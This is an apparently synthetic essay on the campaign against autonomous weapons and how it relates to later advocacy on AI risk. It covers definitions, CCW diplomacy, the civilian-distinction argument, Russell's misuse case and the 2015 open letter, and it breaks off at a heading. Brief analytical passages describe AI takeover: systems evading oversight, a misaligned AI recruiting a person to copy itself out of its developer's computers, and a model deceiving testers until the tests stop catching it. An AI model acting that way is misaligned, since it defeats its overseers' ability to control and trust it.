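# How the campaign against autonomous weapons shaped later advocacy on AI risk

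## The campaign, the UN convention and the two fears about AI

The campaign against autonomous weapons is an international effort to ban, or at least restrict, weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Disarmament organisations began it in 2012, and AI researchers joined in large numbers from 2015. Governments have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. Some of the researchers also feared that AI might one day far exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks (superintelligence) and escape human control, but they mostly kept this fear out of the weapons debate. From 2023 it became the subject of separate public campaigns, run in part by some of the same people and organisations.

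### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, uses nearly the same definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes how these weapons work. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape or a radar signal. Software compares the reading with a "target profile", a general description of, say, a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or where or when, as the ICRC adviser Neil Davison explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

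The Israeli Harpy meets the definition. It is a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that can stay over an area until it finds a target. It looks for radar signals and dives at their source without anyone first approving the particular radar. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), Paul Scharre, who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, named it as one of the few existing examples. To his knowledge, no one had yet used it in combat in its fully autonomous mode.

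A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a human crew picks the target and fires, even if from another continent. When AI researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons in an open letter in July 2015, Defense One (2015) explained that the letter was not about killing someone in the Middle East from a shipping container outside Las Vegas.

The border between these two cases is blurry. The ICRC also counts landmines as autonomous weapons, along with the guns that some warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. The political scientist Frank Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, called such guns merely automatic, since they repeat preprogrammed actions within tight limits. According to Sauer, diplomats were instead thinking of mobile weapons that would hunt for a variety of targets in open surroundings. Scharre illustrated the difficulty with a soldier who sees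 a tank and fires a missile. If the missile can search one kilometre for one minute, the soldier still controls what it attacks. If it can search 1,000 kilometres for eight hours, it is a completely different kind of weapon, and there is no obvious place in between to draw the line.

The diplomats still have only a provisional wording. It appears in *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), and covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Under the group's rules, no part of the draft is final until the whole draft is final.

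A weapon doesn't have to be intelligent to be autonomous. Landmines, for example, are not intelligent, and the ICRC points out that autonomous weapons need not use AI at all. Conversely, a superintelligent system might have no weapons.

### Error, misuse and takeover

People who worry about autonomous weapons or about advanced AI may be worrying about any of three dangers.

Error is a strike on something the user did not mean to hit. In Davison's example, a shape that matches the profile of a military vehicle turns out to be a civilian car. The ICRC adds causes specific to war: enemies hack or deceive the sensors, and opposing sides' weapons interact in ways nobody foresaw. Better sensors, more testing and tighter limits on where the weapon operates all make error less likely.

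Misuse is harm by people who use AI as they intend to. If a militia sends a swarm of small drones to kill the inhabitants of a town, the drones have not malfunctioned, and making them more reliable would help the militia. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written for Google DeepMind, defines misuse more narrowly, as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. That definition suits a company with a chatbot but fits an arms manufacturer poorly, because the manufacturer may well intend the killing.

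In a takeover, AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Shah and colleagues place this under misalignment, their term for cases where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. According to a summary on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that operate outside anyone's control, perhaps because they have learned to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans (*International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). A government with lawful purposes could lose control of such a system just as a terrorist could.

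The categories overlap. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers, which is both takeover and misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) mainly argues that success in aligning AI, which lowers the risk of takeover, may make catastrophic misuse easier. It also criticizes the usual division between misuse and accidents for leaving out structural risks, which are harms that arise from the interaction of many parties when no single one is at fault. An obvious example is an arms race, which is what the AI researchers warned about in 2015.

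The word "control" is especially confusing because people use it in different senses. Sauer feared that the swarms of two adversaries might react to each other so fast that a crisis would become a war before any human could step in. That would be a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but the swarms would have no aims of their own and would not be rebelling. "Meaningful human control", a standard that the British group Article 36 introduced at the end of 2013, means that people must retain real control over each use of force. People who fear superintelligence mean control over the AI system as a whole. "Existential" is also ambiguous. Mary Wareham called killer robots "a serious existential threat to humanity" in *Passing the Baton*, her farewell after eight years as coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Researchers on existential risk reserve the word for human extinction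 or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which few wars would cause.

### The disarmament organisations and the AI researchers

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations, and most of its founders had campaigned against other weapons before. The political scientists Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Laura Breen (2019), in *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’*, traced its origins through interviews, career histories and the links between organisations' websites. Six groups formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and governments adopted a treaty in 1997. Much the same people then turned to cluster munitions, bombs that scatter smaller bombs over a wide area, and won a second treaty in 2008. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in 2013, its steering committee had eight organisations, including Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and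 the Dutch peace group PAX. Seven had worked closely on landmines or had leaders who had.

The idea came from outside this circle. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, began calling for an international code of conduct in 2007, and in 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with three other academics. The established organisations were slow to take an interest. The political scientist Charli Carpenter reports that Human Rights Watch at first thought the subject "too science-fiction". When it did act, it asked for a complete pre-emptive ban, although Sharkey's committee had favoured regulation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think professional habit largely explains this choice. Regulation would have meant technical arguments about degrees of autonomy, whereas the landmine veterans knew how to campaign for bans. Wareham instead remembers an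 urgent need that officials had been waiting for someone to take up. The two accounts are compatible. Maps of website links cannot show motives, but the interviews make it clear that the method came from the older campaigns.

The AI researchers came to the issue by a different route. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) works on existential risk, and Defense One introduced it in 2015 as a group concerned with "making sure humanity stays in charge of our technological future". Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded it. Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, had the idea for the 2015 letter, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) reported that Russell and Toby Walsh, another AI professor, had announced the letter and that FLI had helped organise it. Russell,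 Tegmark and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who also signed, had warned of superintelligence in a newspaper article the year before. Many of the other signatories did not share that worry or had never spoken about it.

These two groups helped each other but never became one organization with one strategy. FLI was not on the founding steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), the Campaign welcomed the letter and sent readers to FLI's website for the text. Three years later, Wareham and other members of the Campaign were guests on FLI's podcast. Sharkey's roboticists belonged to the Campaign from the start, so the two groups were not neatly divided into campaigners and scientists.

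Both groups took their case to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. One protocol banned blinding lasers in advance, an encouraging precedent. But states negotiated the landmine and cluster-munition treaties outside the CCW, after talks inside it had fallen short or stalled. Any one of the convention's 128 member states can block a decision. The latest round of talks, in November 2026, ended with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

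### The main events from 2012 to 2018

- **5 March 2012:** Article 36 becomes the first non-governmental organisation to call publicly for a ban.
- **October 2012:** Activists meet in New York and found the Campaign. This is Wareham's date; Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen give 17 November.
- **19 November 2012:** Human Rights Watch publishes *Losing Humanity*, a report that calls for a ban.
- **21 November 2012:** The US Defense Department issues a directive that asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.
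- **23 April 2013:** The Campaign launches in London, with a friendly-looking robot outside Parliament.
- **May 2014:** CCW states hold their first informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons.
- **April 2015:** The British government comes out against a ban.
- **28 July 2015:** AI researchers release their open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires.
- **December 2016:** CCW states set up the Group of Governmental Experts.
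- **November 2017:** The group meets for the first time, and the short film *Slaughterbots* appears.
- **July 2018:** FLI announces a pledge by companies and researchers not to help build lethal autonomous weapons.
- **November 2018:** The Campaign counts 28 states in favour of a ban.

### Framing

Framing a problem means choosing which of its features to stress, which shapes what kind of problem it appears to be and who should solve it. Landmines are the standard example. Soldiers and diplomats had treated them as an arms control issue, a question of what each army gives up. Campaigners used photographs, counts of amputees and figures for lost farmland to present them as a humanitarian crisis, and doctors and aid workers became authorities on the subject. The campaign against nuclear weapons started with ordinary anti-war slogans and made the same change three years later, in 2010.

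Autonomous weapons were harder to present in this way because they had no victims yet. Laura Boillot, who had managed the cluster-munition campaign, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that the earlier work had relied on the victims' perspective and that "we can't do that with killer robots". Supporters of a ban also had different concerns. Of the 28 states that backed one by 2018, 26 had ties to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, and many of them worried mainly that the weapons would widen the military gap between rich and poor. The host of FLI's 2018 podcast played down the fear of runaway AI, telling listeners that "no one thinks the Terminator is in our future" and that malicious AI was the last thing most signatories of the pledge were worried about.

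### How to tell influence from resemblance

Later advocates on AI risk wrote open letters and asked for treaties, as the campaign against autonomous weapons had. This resemblance is the weakest kind of evidence for influence, because opponents of nuclear weapons did the same in the 1950s, and both later campaigns could have copied them. The strongest evidence is a later advocate's statement that the weapons campaign taught them something. Such a statement can still mislead, since people misremember and like to give their choices a history, but others can at least check the connection it describes. The second-strongest evidence is the same person or organisation using a method again. A group that ran one open letter and then another probably learned from the first, though it may have taken the idea from somewhere else both times.

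All three kinds of evidence connect the landmine campaign to the one against killer robots. Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that the landmine campaign was "the backbone" of what came after it. Wareham and Jody Williams, who had coordinated the landmine campaign, both worked on the new one and asked for the same sort of total ban. The two campaigns also used the same humanitarian language, but that alone would have shown only that such language was common among disarmament groups.

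A campaign can also learn the wrong lesson from an earlier one. At a meeting at Harvard Law School in 2018, disarmament professionals warned one another against applying identical tactics to every weapon like a "wind-up" machine. The questions for AI risk are therefore what the people who warned of extinction in 2023, and who sought treaties in 2025 and 2026, learned from the fight over autonomous weapons about coalitions, messages and negotiations, and whether those lessons were right for a different kind of danger.

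## The argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began by arguing that autonomous weapons would kill civilians because they could not tell them from soldiers. Human Rights Watch made this case in *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report released with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic in November 2012. When it announced the report, Human Rights Watch (2012) asked governments to ban the weapons in advance "because of the danger they pose to civilians in armed conflict". One of its examples was children playing with toy guns. A soldier will usually see that the children are playing, but a machine might detect only people carrying weapons.

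### The premises

The argument depends on the principle of distinction, the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants. *Losing Humanity* called it "arguably the bedrock principle of international humanitarian law", which is the formal name for the law of war. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. The law of war forbids weapons that nobody can direct at specific military targets.
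2. Telling civilians from combatants takes human judgement about what people are doing and why.
3. Machines lack this judgement and will go on lacking it.
4. Autonomous weapons would therefore break the law of war.
5. Governments should therefore ban them before anyone builds them.

The claim about human judgement was strong in 2012. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer supported a ban but thought this was the wrong main argument for it. They still agreed that no existing or foreseeable software could tell civilians from soldiers. The law defines civilians only as people who do not belong to the armed forces, and whether someone is a civilian often depends on the situation. Programmers cannot reduce that to a rule, and Rosert and Sauer did not think machine learning would solve the problem either.

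The argument's weak premise is that machines will never learn to tell civilians from soldiers. A landmine works by exploding under whoever steps on it, but an autonomous weapon's ability to tell people apart depends on its sensors and software, which engineers keep improving. If these improve enough, the objection will no longer hold. If the weapons become better than human soldiers at recognising civilians, concern for civilians will be a reason to use them.

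Diplomats saw early that this argument might weaken as the technology improved. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015) records what governments said when the CCW discussed autonomous weapons that April. Poland doubted that the weapons could meet the legal requirements "at [the] present level of technological advancement", which left open whether later ones could. Greece asked what the legal basis for a ban would be if the weapons could fully comply with the law of war. The only one its delegate could think of was the Martens Clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Greece doubted that this was enough for a new treaty. Israel suggested that prudent use of the weapons might even help armies obey the law.

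Three years later the American government devoted a working paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), to that idea. Its main claim was that automated targeting lets weapons hit military targets more accurately, with less harm to nearby civilians. One of its examples was the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The paper concluded that states should encourage such technology instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it.

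The evidence for this was weaker than it looked. A crew had chosen the bridge as the target and the guidance system only helped the bombs reach it, so the example did little to show that software could pick out a fighter in a crowd. Some of the other weapons in the paper did search for and classify targets themselves, but most of the examples involved hitting what a person had already selected. Still, because the Campaign had made the protection of civilians the test, the Americans only had to argue that better technology would protect civilians well. They did not have to prove that machines could recognise them in every situation. They also pointed out that the treaty against cluster munitions, which campaigners regarded as a model, allows more accurate weapons whose bomblets each detect and engage a single target.

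In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch also argued that machines lack human qualities that sometimes restrain soldiers from killing civilians, and that victims would struggle to hold anyone accountable. More accurate sensors would not solve either problem. But Rosert and Sauer found that all the major supporters of a ban put the threat to civilians first, so opponents had most reason to attack that argument.

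### Russell's appeal to self-interest

Stuart Russell, who later proposed the researchers' 2015 letter, disliked the argument from the start. In February 2013, as a member of Human Rights Watch's Northern California committee, he received an email asking him to support the new campaign. He wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) that the email puzzled him, because the organisation had investigated atrocities by humans for more than four decades and was now worried about robots that might shoot children holding toy guns. He replied to the email that computer scientists could perhaps start with a professional code of conduct, including a rule against designing algorithms that can decide to kill people.

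He was blunter in an interview with the AI company Zeta Alpha (2023), saying that to an AI researcher, the claim that robots could not tell civilians from legitimate targets was "sort of an insult". His first thought was that researchers could solve the problem. Then he considered where the technology would lead, and told Human Rights Watch that he disagreed with its arguments but still wanted a ban.

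The two versions don't quite match, although Russell may have written more than once. He also misremembered the origin of *Losing Humanity*, tracing it to a 2013 UN report that came out about six months after it. His recollections are good evidence of what he came to think, but weaker evidence of the order of events.

In April 2015 Russell addressed the CCW in Geneva as an invited expert. He doubted that moral arguments would move the governments that mattered, especially as each distrusted the morals of the others, so he appealed to national self-interest. He began by arguing that a weapon without a human operator can be much smaller and cheaper than a tank or a helicopter. A quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish and kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them.

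The need for pilots limits how many remotely piloted drones anyone can use at once, but a single person could launch a whole container of autonomous ones. Russell concluded that the weapons would become cheap, "scalable" weapons of mass destruction, meaning that anyone who wanted to kill more people could buy more of them. Terrorists and criminal gangs could afford them, as could governments. He called the scenario speculative, and in 2023 he said nobody had yet begun to manufacture such weapons on a massive scale.

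Better accuracy makes autonomous weapons more dangerous if people misuse them. A swarm that recognised people reliably could kill all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or everyone in a particular ethnic group. Russell therefore came to see the focus on accidental targeting as "a strategic mistake". He also disagreed with supporters of the weapons, including the American and British governments, who said that accurate weapons would spare civilians. They were assuming that people would use autonomous weapons much as they already used drones. If more groups used them, more often and against different targets, more civilians could die even though each strike was more precise.

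Mark Gubrud, a member of Noel Sharkey's committee of roboticists and academics, heard the speech and reported on it for The New Atlantis (2015). According to Gubrud, Russell complained that the diplomats were discussing only the next few years. He asked them what the end point of an arms race would be, and whether humanity would want to reach it. He also raised "long-term concerns about the controllability of artificial intelligence" and asked whether it was wise to begin by arming it. China's opening statement had mentioned Russell's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about superintelligence. The fear of takeover therefore did come up at the UN, if only briefly, though Russell left it out of his 2022 account.

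Gubrud does not mention weapons of mass destruction or national self-interest. Russell may have sharpened these parts of the argument afterwards, but he did not invent them years later. In May 2015 he and three other researchers contributed to *Robotics* (2015), a comment in *Nature*, and he told Zeta Alpha that his *Nature* article had made the same argument and then become the open letter.

The speech appealed to governments' self-interest. It made Russell popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but unpopular with the Americans and the British, whose governments he most needed to persuade. Cuba and Pakistan already wanted a ban. Russell suspected that the American and British delegates disliked his argument because they wanted to stay ahead of any enemy that might develop such weapons.

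He still hoped that they would change their minds, because he thought they had accepted the same reasoning about biological weapons. In 1966, by his account, a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that these weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that the weapons would make the United States less safe, and gave them up in 1969 without waiting for other countries. Britain then helped start negotiations on the treaty that banned them. By this reasoning, a superpower with nuclear weapons gains little from another way to kill huge numbers of people, and loses a great deal if poor countries and terrorists can afford one.

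The comparison with biological weapons is weaker where autonomous weapons are useful in ordinary battles. Germs act slowly and can infect the army that releases them, so Nixon gave up little by renouncing them. An army without autonomous weapons might lose to one that had them. In 2023 Russell himself said the major problem was mistrust between the United States and China, since the Americans would not expect China to respect a ban. Nixon did not need such trust, because he thought the United States was better off without biological weapons whatever other countries did.

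Russell's argument also supports a narrower ban than the Campaign wanted, because nobody is going to buy millions of autonomous submarines. In late 2019 Max Tegmark brought together supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons at his house, where they discussed a compromise that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload. This would ban swarms of tiny drones but let the major powers keep their submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thought this would be better than nothing, but he worried that governments would in effect be accepting that machines may decide whom to kill.

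### Human dignity

Rosert and Sauer saw the same weakness in the argument about civilians and proposed a different replacement. They wanted campaigners to argue primarily that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, because the machine does not understand what it means to take a life and treats the victim as a data point. This objection applies to killing soldiers as much as to killing children, and better sensors would not remove it.

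Rosert and Sauer preferred this argument for both moral and tactical reasons. Objecting to autonomous weapons because they hit civilians seems to imply that killing soldiers with them is fine, which Rosert and Sauer did not accept. Tactically, they thought it unlikely but possible that machines would learn to distinguish civilians, and meanwhile supporters of a ban kept getting drawn into hypothetical disputes about future technology. Governments might also settle for allowing the weapons only where there are few civilians, such as on the high seas.

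Critics say that dignity is too vague a concept to support a ban. Rosert and Sauer reply that "civilian" and "proportionality" are vague as well, and that the law of war depends on them. Critics also object that a dead person is equally dead whether a human or a machine did the killing. Rosert and Sauer answer that a death is arbitrary if nobody decided on it, and that a society that sends machines may lose touch with humanitarian norms if none of its soldiers has to live with having killed. The point about society is a prediction, though, and people can argue about it much as they argue about future sensors.

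Canada raised the hardest objection at the 2015 meeting, when its delegate asked about "the dignity of those whose lives could be saved" by the weapons. Even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, Rosert and Sauer would have to reject them, because they consider it wrong in itself to delegate the decision to kill to an algorithm. Their argument would still apply if the weapons improved, because it does not depend on how many people die, but this is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the number of deaths matters most.

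They also expected dignity to appeal to the public. In the polls they cite, 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. These figures do not show that dignity was the reason for this opposition.

The Campaign moved in this direction too. Human Rights Watch (2018) stressed that organisations of many kinds had called for a ban "particularly on moral grounds". By 2021 the Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, was describing autonomous killing as the ultimate form of "digital dehumanisation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2021). *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) defines the term as a process that reduces people to data points, which others then use to make decisions that harm them. Digital dehumanisation was a central theme when 68 campaigners from 29 countries met in Costa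 Rica in February 2023.

The Campaign's demands changed along with its language. According to Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, the Campaign at first wanted to prohibit systems that by their nature attack without meaningful human control. It later also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for rules to keep humans in control of all other autonomous weapons. Even a weapon that never confused a soldier with a civilian would be illegal under that ban. The clinic also objected that such weapons are vulnerable to algorithmic bias. This objection has the same weakness as the earlier argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because developers can promise to fix the problem.

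Digital dehumanisation covers many automated decisions that have nothing to do with war. SGI (2023), a Buddhist organisation that takes part in the Campaign, said that the concept put killer robots in the context of "present-day reality" instead of treating them as a futuristic problem. That brought the Campaign closer to people who worry about what computers already do to them, but not to people who worry about superintelligence. The change has lasted, and both dignity and digital dehumanisation appear in the statement of purpose that opens Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* of 2025.

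The ethical argument was older than Rosert and Sauer's article, although the Campaign did adopt the article's image of the data point. Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, had raised dignity in 2013. According to Wareham, Human Rights Watch said at the 2015 CCW meeting that ethical and moral considerations were far more significant than the law of war.

### What the argument achieved

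The best defence of the original argument is that it suited the CCW, where the Campaign had to make it. The convention's full name refers to conventional weapons that may be deemed "to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". Calling autonomous weapons indiscriminate used the convention's own terms, and the same charge had already helped win bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Dignity had no comparable standing there. Rosert and Sauer conceded that it was not a crucial concept in the CCW, but replied that campaigners could use it in the UN General Assembly or in talks outside the UN.

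According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, Heyns reported to the UN Human Rights Council a month after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched, and by November 2013 the 117 states in the CCW had agreed by consensus to hold a meeting of experts. The Campaign called this consensus "a rare feat in today's disarmament diplomacy". Russell, despite his criticism, accepts that accidental targeting was one of the main concerns that led to the first meeting.

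It is hard to say how much of this the argument about civilians achieved by itself. Heyns listed many objections, and states that agree to a meeting commit to very little. The early emphasis also had a lasting drawback. In August 2018 the Group of Governmental Experts produced ten possible guiding principles for its work. By Rosert and Sauer's count, five were about law and none mentioned dignity.

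Russell's verdict therefore seems too harsh for 2012 and 2013, when the Campaign mainly needed governments to take the subject seriously. It is more convincing for later years, when opponents had a good reply and campaigners still led with the danger to civilians. But nobody knows whether a different argument would have worked better. Russell made his own argument to the Americans and the British in 2015, and they remained opposed to a treaty.

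### Arguing from the failures of current AI models

Many people who warn about AI point to what current models get wrong. For example, someone might argue that governments should restrict powerful AI because chatbots make things up. This has the same structure as the argument about toy guns. The developer can reply that the next model makes fewer mistakes and so, by that reasoning, is safer. Yet a more reliable model may be more useful to someone planning an attack. If it has learned to pursue goals its developers did not intend, it may also be better at pursuing them.

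One way to test such an argument is to ask whether it would still hold if the system did its job perfectly. Arguments about misuse pass easily, as Russell's did. The test is more complicated for arguments about takeover. Greater skill would not answer them, because a system can be extremely good at its tasks and still act against people's wishes. Reliable obedience would, but a safety advocate should be glad if developers achieved that.

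The Campaign wanted a permanent ban, but it based much of its case on a limitation that might be temporary. Someone who wants a pause until AI is safe, by contrast, can reasonably use an argument that will lapse once AI is safe. However, the visible failures may disappear before AI is safe. If a model deceives its testers and the developer trains it until the tests no longer catch it, the model may have become honest, or it may have become better at deceiving. Advocates who cite such a failure have a stronger case if they can explain what caused it and why more capable models would be likely to share the cause.

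Russell was well placed to apply the lesson to AI risk, because he had warned about superintelligence as well as weapons, but in his 2022 essay and 2023 interview he applied it only to weapons. Those two sources show a parallel that other advocates could have used, but they don't show whether any did.

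## The 2015 open letter and its silence on superintelligence

Russell told diplomats in Geneva that autonomous weapons would let almost anyone kill on a large scale. Three months later, on 28 July 2015, AI researchers made the same argument to the public in an open letter. The letter is only 437 words long, according to Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*. It does not mention superintelligence, human extinction or machines that escape human control, although Russell, Tegmark and Hawking had all publicly warned about superintelligence.

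### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) opens with the usual definition of autonomous weapons. It gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them, and it excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The letter predicted that such weapons would be feasible within years, not decades.

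The letter gives one sentence to the older debate about the weapons, saying that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce the owner's casualties but might make it easier to go to war. It then calls whether to start a global AI arms race the key question. It describes a race as "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare or expensive materials, so the letter predicts that every significant power would mass-produce them. They would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach the black market. Terrorists, dictators and warlords would then use them to assassinate people, subdue populations and kill particular ethnic groups.

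Nearly all of this is misuse, and none of it depends on the weapons hitting the wrong people. But not every signatory accepted the whole argument. Mark Gubrud, who had reported on Russell's speech in Geneva, signed the letter but told Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine, that the main danger was superpowers with stockpiles of AI weapons. He dismissed the threat from small groups.

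The letter also appealed to researchers' professional pride. It compared them to chemists and biologists, few of whom want to work on chemical or biological weapons. Most AI researchers, it said, similarly do not want to build AI weapons, and they do not want others to tarnish the field by doing so and cause "a major public backlash against AI". Russell explained this fear in an NPR interview, transcribed in WJCT's *Tech Experts Warn Of Artificial Intelligence Arms Race In Open Letter* (2015). He said it would not take many videos of a flying robot chasing someone down and killing them for people to turn against AI and robots in general. When the interviewer doubted that most researchers were so reluctant, given how closely science and defence work together, Russell pointed to the number of signatures, which showed that many researchers agreed but not that most did.

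Jerry Kaplan, who taught the ethics of AI at Stanford, attacked the comparison with chemistry and biology in the New York Times. *Robot Weapons* (Kaplan, 2015) pointed out that nobody can control a chemical weapon after releasing it, whereas an AI weapon might spare civilians or stop on command. Kaplan imagined a landmine with a cheap camera that could tell adults from children and soldiers from civilians. He argued that it would be a great improvement on existing mines, yet the letter called for banning it. Kaplan was right that the weapons differ in this way, but the letter was concerned with people who would want to kill civilians, and they would not choose a mine designed to spare them.

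The letter's last sentence calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" appears nowhere else in the letter and is not defined. Walsh later explained, in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, that the letter was not meant to oppose defensive weapons such as the Phalanx, a gun that protects ships from missiles.

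Some of the vagueness was intentional. Walsh told Communications of the ACM that they had avoided defining autonomy precisely to give diplomats room to bargain. Moshe Vardi, the magazine's editor-in-chief, thought no one could make the concept precise. He noted in *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the killer robot in the film *The Terminator* does not choose its victim. Skynet, the computer network that sends it, does that, so by the letter's definition the Terminator is arguably not an autonomous weapon.

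Signing also committed people to very little. Russell said it could be morally consistent to call for a ban while working on AI weapons, for example to defend one's country against an enemy that already had them. That presumably made it easier for researchers with military funding to sign.

### The January letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had published a different letter six months earlier. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) concerned AI as a whole. It said that AI might help eradicate disease and poverty, and asked for more research on making AI safe and useful. Its central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

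The July letter included nothing like this. Its concern was that AI weapons would do exactly what their owners wanted. The January letter covers both misuse and takeover, at least in principle, because a system that does what "we" want would not serve a warlord or pursue goals of its own.

However, the January letter does not mention superintelligence or extinction either. It refers readers to a longer document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), for examples of relevant research. Popular Science reported that the letter covered everyday problems such as privacy and accidents at work, as well as the possibility that machines might exterminate humanity. FLI was already careful about what it asked people to sign, and none of these topics is in the letter itself, so they evidently came from the longer document.

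FLI's broader concern about advanced AI was already public. When two University of Washington professors signed the January letter, the university's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015) described FLI as focusing on the risks of human-level AI. FLI also funded work on weapons from the $10 million that Elon Musk had donated for AI safety projects. On 1 July 2015, four weeks before the weapons letter, it approved $104,000 for the political scientist Heather Roff and the group Article 36 to study autonomous weapons and meaningful human control. FLI therefore treated the two subjects as related in its grantmaking, although it did not connect them in the weapons letter.

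### Whether the omission was deliberate

The organisers must have been aware of superintelligence when they left it out of the weapons letter. Russell headed the January letter's list of prominent signatories, and Tegmark was the contact for questions about it. In April Russell had raised the long-term control of AI with the diplomats in Geneva. Around the time of the weapons letter, he also told the journal *Science* that AI might come to threaten human existence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Researcher*.

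Walsh made the clearest statement about the letter's scope a few days after its release. Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had called the letter misguided and perhaps reckless in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015). Walsh summarised Galliott as thinking that the real worry was sentient robots, and replied in The Conversation: "We do not discuss sentient weapons at all." He added that the call for a ban was "independent of whether robots ever gain sentience" and that even stupid AI in killer robots would be a very bad thing.

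Walsh therefore knew that the letter excluded the Terminator and was content with that. But sentience, the capacity to feel, is different from superintelligence, since a system could outwit everyone without feeling anything. Walsh was also answering a critic afterwards, so his reply explains what the letter meant better than it explains how its contents were chosen.

Russell also emphasised misuse. In Business Insider's *Here's the real reason researchers issued a dire warning about weapons*, he said that warlords, guerrillas and governments would use the weapons to terrorise people, as they already used Kalashnikovs. He complained to NPR that journalists put pictures of Terminators on their articles "no matter what I talk about". He thought people could tell science fiction from reality, and he wanted to prevent the fiction from becoming real. Tegmark described the letter as a refusal by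 experts, telling Vice that the people building the technology were saying "they don't want anything to do with this". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots repeated his remark when it welcomed the letter.

In these statements, all three men presented the letter as a warning about weapons in human hands. None of them said they had left out superintelligence to attract more signatures or seem more respectable. FLI's host played down runaway AI in the 2018 podcast, which shows that FLI was deliberately keeping the subjects apart by then, but this is weaker evidence about 2015.

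The reason for the letter's silence on superintelligence has to be inferred. Perhaps there was simply no reason to discuss anything else in a letter meant to influence UN talks on weapons. Even the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which had Russell, Musk and Hawking as advisers, presented the letter purely as a call for a weapons ban in its announcement, *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015).

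The paragraph about a backlash suggests another reason for the omission. The letter asked researchers to protect AI's reputation, and a warning that AI might exterminate humanity would have damaged that reputation far more than armed quadcopters would. Whether or not this was why the letter left out superintelligence, including it would have undermined one of the letter's main appeals to colleagues.

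### Who signed

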